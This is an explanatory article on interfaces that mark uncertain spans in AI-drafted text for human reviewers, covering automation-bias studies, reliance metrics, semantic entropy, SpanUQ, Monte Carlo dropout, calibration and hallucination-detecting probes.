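# Interfaces that show human reviewers which parts of an AI output are uncertain

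## What reviewers must catch and how their reliance is measured

An uncertainty display is an interface feature that marks the parts of an AI-written text most likely to be wrong, so that the reviewer knows where to look. Such displays matter wherever an AI system writes the draft and a person is responsible for the final version, as when a doctor signs a clinical note, a translator delivers a contract, or a programmer accepts a code change. The large language models that write these drafts produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones, and a typical draft contains few false ones, so the reviewer's difficulty is mostly in finding them. Checking every line against the source can use up the time that the draft should have saved, while a quick read misses errors.

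Some displays help people find errors, while others mainly change how much people trust the system or how often they accept its output, whether or not the output is correct. We need a few definitions and some arithmetic to tell these effects apart.

### A note with 100 claims

Take an invented case. A patient with high blood pressure and a sore knee sees a doctor for twenty minutes. An AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the record, produces a note containing 100 statements that someone could check one at a time. Ninety-seven are right. The other three are these:

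- The draft gives the dose of the patient's blood-pressure tablet, amlodipine, as 10 mg. The patient said 5 mg.
- The draft describes the lungs as clear. The doctor never listened to them.
- The draft has the patient no longer taking ibuprofen. The patient spoke only of cutting down.

The error rate is roughly realistic. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences in which 1.47% had no basis in the original data. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) remark in *One note in three* that the usual reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. Their audit confirmed 618 errors in 565 notes from three commercial products.

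A *claim* is a single statement that can be right or wrong by itself. A sentence often contains several. "Takes amlodipine 10 mg every morning" contains claims about the drug, the dose and the timing, and only the dose is wrong. A *span* is a continuous stretch of text, from one word to a clause, that an interface can mark and a reviewer can check separately. The span to mark here is "10 mg". A *token* is the unit of text that a language model produces at each step, often a word or part of one, so "amlodipine" may take several. The model assigns probabilities to tokens, but the doctor checks claims, so a display built on those probabilities has to translate them into uncertainty about claims.

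An *unsupported span* is one that the source document or other reliable evidence does not confirm. All three errors qualify, but some take more work to expose than others. The doctor can check the dose by finding one moment in the recording, but has to go through the whole recording, or rely on memory, to be sure that nobody examined the lungs.

An *omission* is something that should be in the text but is missing. Suppose the patient also mentioned a rash after taking penicillin, and the draft leaves it out. The rash is not among the 100 claims, so the interface has no span to mark. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, says that omissions may be especially hard to identify because the reviewer has to notice an absence.

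"Wrong" can also mean either that a statement disagrees with the source or that it is false. If the patient misremembered and really takes 10 mg, the draft's "10 mg" is true but unsupported, and a faithful "5 mg" would have been false. In practice, a note can be faithful but false when the source contains errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. A reviewer who compared those passages with the interpreter's words would have found no discrepancy.

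Working definitions sometimes mix the two meanings. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study of AI-written discharge documents, defines hallucinations as content that the source documents do not support. Under the same heading, it lists recommendations that depart from established guidelines, which is a question about medicine and needs a different check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between spotting a clinically wrong statement without a source and verifying a note against its transcript. A reviewer could catch the amlodipine error by checking the recording, but not from medical knowledge alone, because 5 mg and 10 mg are both ordinary doses.

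### Automation bias

People who review a machine's output tend to favour its suggestions, even when other evidence contradicts them. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is its best-known demonstration in medical imaging. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram appeared beside a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

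Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly.

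The two percentages come from different sets of mammograms, and the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how well they would have read the 12 cases without help. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but not how large the effect is in an ordinary clinic.

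*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing comparison on a small scale. Nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The exact numbers deserve little weight with only 30 readings per group, but the false marks clearly influenced the inexperienced readers.

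Reviewers can also be misled when an AI fails to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The group was small, and the test set was deliberately rich in errors. But the result is directly relevant to any interface that marks only some spans, because reviewers may assume the unmarked text has already been checked.

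Advice in prose has a similar influence. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the investigators had planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions on three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course did not prevent the harm, but such courses may still be useful, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The physicians were also free to ignore the model, so their position differed from that of a reviewer asked to sign a draft it wrote.

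### What happens when clinicians edit drafts

*For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a pilot trial described in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), eight physicians edited AI drafts for six simulated eye patients while nine others wrote the same documents from scratch. Specialists who did not know how each document was produced rated the unedited drafts lowest and, in most respects, preferred the edited drafts to the documents written from scratch. Discharge summaries took about 59 seconds less with a draft and referrals about 53 seconds more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

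Some errors survive review, however. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians edited the draft containing the invented treatment. Five deleted the treatment, and the least experienced left it in. One error and six physicians are too few to estimate a detection rate, but reviewing interfaces are meant to prevent this kind of miss.

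In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by a model and some by physicians, and made over 20% fewer edits to the model's drafts. Senior physicians then rated the finished versions as equal in overall quality, but scored those that began as AI drafts about one point worse on a ten-point scale for confabulation, meaning invented content. Most of the inventions were minor. According to the paper, this is the first evidence that such drafts may lead clinicians who are short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now. The ratings don't show whether the residents edited the AI drafts less carefully or those drafts had more invented content to begin with, but in either case some of it remained after editing.

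A reader who accepts a false word may have doubted it briefly or not at all. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, to look for the difference. The 27 participants looked at a photograph for six seconds, read a description of it one word at a time, and then judged whether the two matched. An AI model had written all the descriptions, and half of them contained a false detail. Participants judged 84.29% of the descriptions correctly.

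When they caught a false word, their brain response differed from the response to true words, starting within about a tenth of a second. When they missed one, no comparison with true words reached statistical significance. A classifier trained on the recordings separated caught false words from true ones with a score of 0.94 within individual participants, but scored only 0.53 for missed false words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample was large enough to detect only medium or large effects, so missed errors may still have produced a weak response.

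Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent, coherent wording keeps the error from triggering any check, but this is an interpretation because the experiment did not vary fluency. People also had to check the sentence against their memory of the photograph, which was no longer on the screen, whereas a doctor can go back to the recording. But a doctor who feels no doubt about "10 mg" has no reason to go back. If missed errors really produce no signal in the reader, something other than the reader's own doubt has to prompt the check.

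### Scoring the flags

A *flag* is any visible mark that asks the reviewer to check a span. Two measures describe how well a set of flags matches the errors. *Precision* is the share of flagged spans that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong spans that are flagged.

Suppose an interface flags ten of the 100 claims in the note, including the amlodipine dose and the ibuprofen. Precision is 2/10, or 20%, and recall is 2/3, or 67%. The claim of clear lungs is among the 90 unflagged claims, where the doctor is now less likely to look. An interface that flagged all 100 claims would have 100% recall and 3% precision, but the doctor would be no better off. People also stop responding to flags when many are unfounded, which is known as alarm fatigue. Neither measure accounts for the omitted penicillin rash, because both count spans and an omission has none.

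### Scoring the reviewer

Good flags don't help if reviewers ignore them or respond by distrusting everything. Medical Economics (2026) recommends tracking the percentage of AI-drafted notes that doctors edit, as the health system UC Davis did, and treating a physician who stops editing altogether as a warning sign. This is a sensible way to detect total neglect, but a doctor who rewrites correct sentences and misses a wrong dose can also have a normal editing rate.

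The more informative approach is to score good and bad advice separately. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use three measures:

- **RLR** (relative LLM reliance) = good advice accepted ÷ all good advice
- **RSR** (relative self-reliance) = bad advice rejected ÷ all bad advice
- **ARR** (appropriate reliance ratio) = RLR ÷ (1 − RSR)

Each person answers a question alone, sees the model's advice, and answers again. Advice is good if following it would improve the first answer, and bad otherwise. Only cases where the first answer differs from the advice count, because someone who already agreed with the model gives no evidence of relying on it. A low RLR means *under-reliance*, or rejecting correct output, and a low RSR means *over-reliance*, or accepting incorrect output. Since 1 − RSR is the rate of accepting bad advice, ARR compares the rate of accepting good advice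 with the rate of accepting bad advice. An ARR of 1 means people accept both equally often, so they are not distinguishing between them. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output, so it requires both RLR and RSR to be high.

The ratio can flatter a display that has only made people more cautious. Consider an invented test of a new interface:

| | Old interface | New interface |
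|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted (RLR) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Bad advice rejected (RSR) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bad advice accepted (1 − RSR) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ARR | 1.20 | 1.29 |

Acceptance of good advice and acceptance of bad advice have each dropped by 15 points, which lowers over-reliance and raises ARR. With 100 pieces of good advice and 100 of bad, people would still make 110 correct decisions under either interface (60 + 50 under the old one, 45 + 65 under the new one). If 97% of the advice were good, as in the clinical note, the share of correct decisions would fall from about 60% to about 46%. A group that accepted 10% of good advice and 5% of bad would have an ARR of 2.0 while rejecting 90% of the good advice. RLR and RSR therefore need to appear side by side, with the ratio as a supplement.

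A doctor reading a draft rarely has a separate first answer, so the measures must be adapted for notes. The nearest equivalents are the share of correct claims left alone and the share of wrong claims corrected. A doctor who signs the example note without reading it scores 97/97 and 0/3. Dividing the share of correct claims left alone by the share of wrong claims left alone gives a ratio of 1. A doctor who corrects two of the errors but makes one correct claim wrong scores 96/97 and 2/3, for a ratio of about 3.

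### From general warnings to particular words

Most AI products carry a notice that the system can make mistakes. Such a notice applies equally to all 100 claims in the note. It may persuade the doctor to be more careful, but it gives no reason to check the dose before the patient's age, and a doctor with two minutes to spare needs to know what to check first. General warnings can still help. Bo and colleagues found that a fixed reminder to verify the advice improved ARR on logic questions, though not on guesses at the number of beans in a jar. In both tasks, however, participants had a single answer to accept or reject, so they did not have to work out where to look.

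A warning also doesn't make an AI's output easier to check, and people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, Dratsch suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, which wouldn't make checking easier either, and showing them the probability of each output, which would.

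Four kinds of display can direct a reviewer to a particular place. *Highlights* colour only the suspect spans. *Confidence shading* tints every word according to confidence, or shows a numerical score instead. *Source links* connect each statement to the passage it came from. *Forced checks* withhold the output or the approval button until the reviewer completes a step. For the amlodipine error, a highlight would colour "10 mg", shading would make it darker than the words around it, a link would open the recording at the patient's "5 mg", and a forced check might require the doctor to enter the dose before signing. The output omits the penicillin rash, so the first three would have nothing to mark or link, and only a compulsory question about allergies would bring it up.

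## Estimating uncertainty from token probabilities and repeated sampling

To highlight "10 mg" in the doctor's draft, an interface needs an uncertainty score that is higher for "10 mg" than for the words around it. It could base this score on the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one to continue the text. The probability of the picked token is its *token probability*. Suppose the model gave "10" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.35, and the software picked "10". The draft would read "10 mg" with no sign that "5" was a plausible alternative.

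### From tokens to words and spans

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, shaded the words of AI-written answers to medical questions according to their uncertainty. They calculated each word's score in four steps:

1. Take the *log probability* of each token, which is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a probability of 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls.
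2. Drop punctuation and formatting tokens, since they contain nothing to check.
3. Average the log probabilities of the pieces that make up each word.
4. Convert the average into an uncertainty score with 1 − exp(average).

If the model wrote "amlodipine" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99, their log probabilities would be −0.105, −0.020 and −0.010. These average −0.045, which gives the word an uncertainty of 0.04. The single token "10", with a probability of 0.6, would have an uncertainty of 0.40.

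The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Averaging these log probabilities instead of summing them is meant to keep long words and sentences from looking doubtful merely because they contain more tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) say in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that averaging has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

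Averaging token probabilities can hide a less probable token when the span is longer than a word. If "mg", "takes", "every" and "morning" have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the average is about 0.92. Using the minimum instead gives the span the score of its least probable token, 0.85.

| Span | Uncertainty from the average | Uncertainty from the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| "10 mg" | 0.23 | 0.40 |
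| "Takes amlodipine 10 mg every morning" | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Averaging the token probabilities dilutes the dose's low probability with the high probabilities of the words around it. Taking the minimum preserves it, but one unusual word can then make a long, accurate sentence look suspect. Both scores share a weakness, because a token probability measures how predictable a word was, which is different from whether it is correct. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The year should be 1903, but the correct word "physicist" also gets a moderately high uncertainty score because many other words could have followed "Polish".

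### Entropy

A token probability describes only the token that the software picked. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread over all the alternatives:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. It is zero when one alternative has all the probability and highest when all alternatives are equally likely. For three alternatives, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

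If three alternatives have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32 nats to the entropy. The total is 1.03 nats, close to the maximum for three alternatives, and it is the same whatever the alternatives mean. If they are "reports", "describes" and "mentions", as in "the patient reports knee pain", the doctor has nothing to check, because every version makes the same claim. If they are 10 mg, 5 mg and 2.5 mg, the doctor should check the dose against the recording.

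Grouping the alternatives by meaning before calculating entropy solves this problem. The three verbs form one group with a probability of 1, so their entropy drops to zero. The doses form three groups with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so their entropy stays at 1.03.

### Semantic entropy

Entropy over meanings is known as *semantic entropy*. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the idea in 2023, and the 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues developed it into the version that later work generally cites. The difficulty is that a model assigns probabilities to tokens and not to meanings, and two sentences can differ in every word and still agree. The method therefore has the model answer the same question several times:

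1. Generate ten answers, letting chance pick each token roughly in proportion to its probability.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculate the entropy over the groups.

One of their examples is a question about the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The answers look almost identical but mean different things, so the method puts them in separate groups, which raises the entropy.

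A simpler version counts answers instead of using their probabilities. If six of ten answers give the dose as 5 mg and four give 10 mg, the groups have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67 nats. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well, which makes it useful for models whose probabilities aren't available.

The researchers tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models. They measured *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping, but many wrong answers still ranked above right ones. The test conditions also differed from clinical documentation, where a scribe always has the transcript. The researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers,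 because the models made too few errors to study when they could read them.

Grouping can also go wrong. When asked when a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly reported uncertainty. The same error could often occur with clinical notes, where one sample might say "amlodipine 5 mg" and another "amlodipine 5 mg every morning".

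### From answers to individual claims

Semantic entropy as described so far scores one short answer, but a reviewer needs a score for each claim in a long text. Regenerating each sentence doesn't provide one, because the new sentence may be about something else. Instead, for each claim, Farquhar and colleagues had a model write questions that the claim would answer, then had the original model answer each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. They tested this method on 150 claims from AI-written biographies of 21 people.

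*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) estimates a claim's uncertainty more directly, by generating the whole text 25 more times, sorting the new versions by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculating the entropy over those three groups. Entropy measures how much the new versions disagree with one another, not with the draft, so a claim that all 25 contradict has an entropy of zero, the same as a claim that all 25 support.

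Both approaches require a lot of extra computation. With the biography method, checking a note with 100 claims and one question per claim takes 300 extra answers, in addition to writing the questions and comparing the answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) tries to reduce the number of samples by estimating semantic entropy from a few and drawing more only until the estimate is good enough. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the extra samples by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal activations.

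*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is unreliable by itself because small changes to a model can considerably shift the probabilities of whole sequences. On this view, an entropy score needs its own margin of error.

### SpanUQ

SpanUQ, a system built by Zhang and colleagues at Amazon and Northeastern University, needs repeated sampling only during training. In their main experiments, Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), answered 20,000 questions, mostly on general knowledge. For each question, the researchers recorded one main answer, generated by always choosing the most probable token, and 20 more generated by random sampling.

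A second model split the main answer into claims and checked whether each of the 20 further answers supported, contradicted or didn't mention each claim. A claim's uncertainty label is the number of answers that contradict it divided by the number that either support or contradict it. If 12 answers support a claim, three contradict it and five don't mention it, the label is 3/15, or 0.2. Unlike the entropy over three groups, this label is highest when every answer that mentions the claim contradicts it. Information missing from the main answer gets no label, because only the main answer is split into claims.

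Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe to find the spans in an answer and predict their labels from Qwen's activations. The trained probe needs no further samples and adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to process the text.

The labels are based entirely on agreement among a model's own answers, so the researchers tested whether they were related to factual accuracy. Five annotators who did not know the labels judged 2,000 spans as correct or incorrect and had to cite an outside reference for each judgement. Of the 291 spans with a label of 0.5 or more, 77.7% were wrong, compared with 8.6% of the 1,709 spans with a label below 0.5.

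Converted to counts, those percentages mean that about 226 of the wrong spans had high labels and about 147 had low ones. An interface that flagged every span labelled 0.5 or higher would have had a precision of 78% and a recall of 61%. Precision would be lower in a typical clinical note, where a smaller share of claims would be wrong. The example note had 3% wrong, against 18.6% of spans in this sample. If the interface flagged the same 61% of wrong claims and 4% of correct ones in that note, the doctor would see about six flags, of which two would be justified.

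These counts concern the labels, which take 20 extra answers to produce. The probe has to do the job without them. Zhang and colleagues report how far the error rate fell when they removed the 20% of spans that each method ranked as most uncertain. Treating the removed spans as flags gives the following approximate figures, with the annotators' judgements as the standard:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
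|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ probe | 51% | 55% |
| Token entropy | 32% | 35% |
| Marking at random | 19% | 20% |

The probe does clearly better than token entropy, but its AUROC of 0.939, against 0.603 for token entropy, overstates the difference. These scores measure how well each method predicts the sampling labels, and the probe was trained on labels of the same kind. It doesn't have that advantage when people judge the truth.

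### Errors that the model repeats

Zhang and colleagues call the wrong spans with low labels "confident hallucinations" and attribute them to the model making the same false claim in every sample. That explanation is a little too strong, because a label below 0.5 allows some disagreement. About 91 of the 147 spans had labels under 0.2, and in most of the others a substantial minority of the answers contradicted the claim. Still, those 91 are about a quarter of all the errors the annotators found, and the samples showed little or no sign of them.

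More samples would not have helped much. Suppose a model gives a wrong dose a probability of 0.99. The chance that 20 samples all repeat the error is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. With thousands of samples, the correct dose would appear in only 1% of them, and the entropy would settle at 0.06 nats. Repeated sampling measures how a model's answers are distributed, so even a perfect measurement would show near certainty when the distribution is concentrated on a wrong answer.

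Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed could have produced a different answer. They explicitly exclude misconceptions learned from training data and systematic failures of reasoning. Errors in the source of a clinical note can also repeat across samples. If the speech recogniser transcribed "five" as "ten", every draft from that transcript will probably contain "10 mg". The same is true of the interpreter errors that AI scribes copied into their notes.

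### Monte Carlo dropout

Another method changes the model slightly between runs and measures how much its token probabilities vary. *Dropout* is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally disable it after training, but *Monte Carlo dropout* leaves it on. The software runs the network over the same text several times, with different units off each time, and records every token's log probability in each run. A token's uncertainty score is the variance of its log probabilities across the runs.

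Measuring how much a token's probability varies across repeated runs can separate tokens that look alike in a single run. If "10" has a probability near 0.6 in all ten runs, the variance is close to zero, but if its probability ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, the variance is large, even though the average may be similar. A stable 0.6 may just mean that there are two good ways to continue the sentence, whereas an unstable probability suggests that the model has no firm basis for the number.

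Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, used the method to highlight doubtful words for professional translators. Before choosing it, they compared several scores with the changes that human editors had made to machine translations. The variance over ten runs matched those changes best, ahead of detectors trained on human-marked translation errors. Translators also change words for style, so a score's match with their edits only partly measures how well it detects errors. The comparison also did not test whether the highlights help translators.

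Each run of Monte Carlo dropout rescores the existing translation instead of generating new text. The method requires control over the network's internals, which is partly why Sarti and colleagues chose an open translation model.

### Calibration

A score can rank spans well but still misstate how likely each one is to be wrong. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups predictions into bands of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. ECE is zero when average confidence equals accuracy in every band.

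*Temperature scaling* is a common correction. A model computes a raw score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature T, before the conversion. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. With T = 3, a choice between two tokens at 0.97 and 0.03 becomes 0.76 and 0.24. Developers choose the T that makes confidence match accuracy most closely on examples with known answers.

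Temperature scaling can either sharpen or soften scores. Zhang and colleagues applied it to an early version of SpanUQ whose scores needed sharpening, and a temperature (T) of 0.83 reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.051 to 0.029.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared three confidence signals in a task where a person described a puzzle piece and an AI model had to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The signals were the raw probabilities of the tokens expressing the model's choice, the same probabilities after temperature scaling, and the model's separate statement of how likely each piece was to be correct. The raw probabilities were overconfident, averaging 0.97 when only 53% of the placements were correct, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44. The separately stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.15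 and were the best of the three at distinguishing right placements from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.65.

However, an AUROC of 0.65 is not much better than guessing, and good calibration alone does not help a reviewer find errors. A system that reported 53% confidence in every placement would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have shown a reviewer which placements to check. Similarly, in a choice between two options, temperature scaling changes the confidence scores but not their order, so an interface that highlights the ten least certain choices would highlight the same ten before and after. The correction matters mainly when people see the number itself or when a flag depends on a fixed cut-off.

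Asking a model for its confidence doesn't always work better than using its token probabilities. In the SpanUQ experiments, Qwen3-14B rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and the ratings had an AUROC of 0.593, slightly below token entropy. The ratings were at a disadvantage because they covered whole answers, while the test was of individual spans. But when the model judged whether its statements were true, it favoured "True" for 93.8% of them, and the resulting scores were close to chance.

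### Which models reveal their probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the probability of every token at every step and the activations that probes need. Commercial providers decide what to release, and their 2026 documentation describes restricted access.

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available, because its reasoning cannot be turned off |
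| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Permitted only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude models, through Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface | Requests for them have no effect |
| Open-weight models on the user's own hardware | Available in full |

The entry for Astra comes from OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log probabilities whenever a model reasons before answering. Even with reasoning off, it is safer to test the particular model, since a developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that such requests worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability settings as ignored. The interface it describes also returns only one answer per request, so 20 samples take 20 requests.

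Reasoning also changes what a token probability means. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer, and the probability of each token in the answer depends partly on that reasoning. Suppose the model's reasoning settles on 10 mg in 40% of runs and on 5 mg in 60%, and the model then copies its conclusion into the note with a probability of 0.99. Whichever dose the doctor sees, its uncertainty score is 0.01. This score does not reflect the uncertainty between the two doses, because the model settled on one before it began the answer. Poelitz and colleagues also cite research suggesting that token probabilities may be less reliable for recent reasoning models.

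Repeated sampling can still reveal the 40–60 split, as long as the model reasons afresh each time. Developers can't adjust the temperature of OpenAI's reasoning models, so they are limited to the variation that the default setting produces. They also pay for the hidden reasoning in every sample, which may be much longer than the note.

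## Training probes and detectors to find unsupported spans

When a model makes the same false claim every time, repeated sampling gives little sign of the error. A classifier trained on examples of true and false claims may still catch it by detecting other patterns that accompany errors. Some classifiers are probes, which use a language model's internal activations as input. Others use the finished text, often along with its source.

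### Labelling errors with evidence

The SpanUQ probe learned to predict agreement among a model's own answers, so it misses the same errors that sampling misses. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) instead took its training labels from the web. It focuses on *entities*, such as names, dates, quantities and citations. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, so a probe can score it as soon as the model writes it, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

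The researchers asked five open-weight models to write long answers, with as many specific details as possible, on subjects from virology to court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels counted as errors. Because the labelling model could also invent things, software discarded any span that did not appear word for word in the answer.

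These labels are good but noisy. A person who looked up 50 of the entities agreed with the labels for 84% of them. In texts containing 904 planted errors, the labelling model caught 81% of the errors but also rejected 16% of the unchanged entities. So some of the probe's apparent mistakes are probably mistakes in the labels.

### How the probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a *hidden state*, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the token in its context. The probe reads the hidden state about 95% of the way up the stack, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and converts it into a probability that the token belongs to a false entity:

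p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, then adds up the results and b. The logistic function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed h to write the token, so the probe adds almost no delay.

An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong.

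Training has to allow for this too. The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is −ln p for a token inside a false entity and −ln(1 − p) for any other token. Suppose the probe gives "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.95. It has found the error, but the losses are 3.00, 3.00, 2.30 and 0.05, so training would push it to raise its scores for three harmless tokens. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

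loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss

The span loss applies cross-entropy only to the highest token score in each entity, so for a true entity it penalises the probe if any token scores high. The researchers gradually raised the weight on this loss, ω, from 0 to 1, so that the probe learned from every token at first and later concentrated on the most informative token in each entity. In the token loss, they gave tokens inside entities ten times the weight of other tokens, which are far more numerous and mostly easy to classify.

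A stronger version adds a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights in the layers below the probe. These weights are trained along with the probe, which makes the hidden states more useful for detecting errors. The adapter also changes what the model writes. When nothing limited those changes, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities, accuracy was 71.2%, and the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

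### How many errors the probe finds

Obeso and colleagues compared the methods on long general answers and on answers to medical questions, which they had kept out of training. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. "Found" is the share of false entities that a method flags when its cut-off is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of true ones.

| Method | General AUROC | General found | Medical AUROC | Medical found |
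|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 30% | 0.647 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 39% | 0.604 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 65% | 0.873 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.905 | 72% | 0.906 | 71% |

The semantic entropy in this comparison came from ten continuations sampled just before each entity. This is cruder than writing questions about each claim, and it may understate how well sampling can work. The probes' lead was also smaller in short answers. On trivia questions with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.938 and the linear probe scored 0.918, although the LoRA version beat both.

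At a 10% false-alarm rate, a probe that performed equally well on the doctor's note would flag about two of the three errors and ten of the 97 correct claims, so fewer than one flag in five would mark an error. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use.

Asking the model directly works less well. The two Llama models had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68 when asked whether particular sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination.

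### Transfer between tasks and models

Probes trained only on long answers did nearly as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia, with an AUROC less than 0.05 lower. On long answers, probes trained on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, however many examples they had. This is unfortunate because short answers are much cheaper to label. The main probes, trained on both, also distinguished wrong solutions to mathematics problems from right ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.875 for the larger Llama with LoRA, even though their training labels concerned entities.

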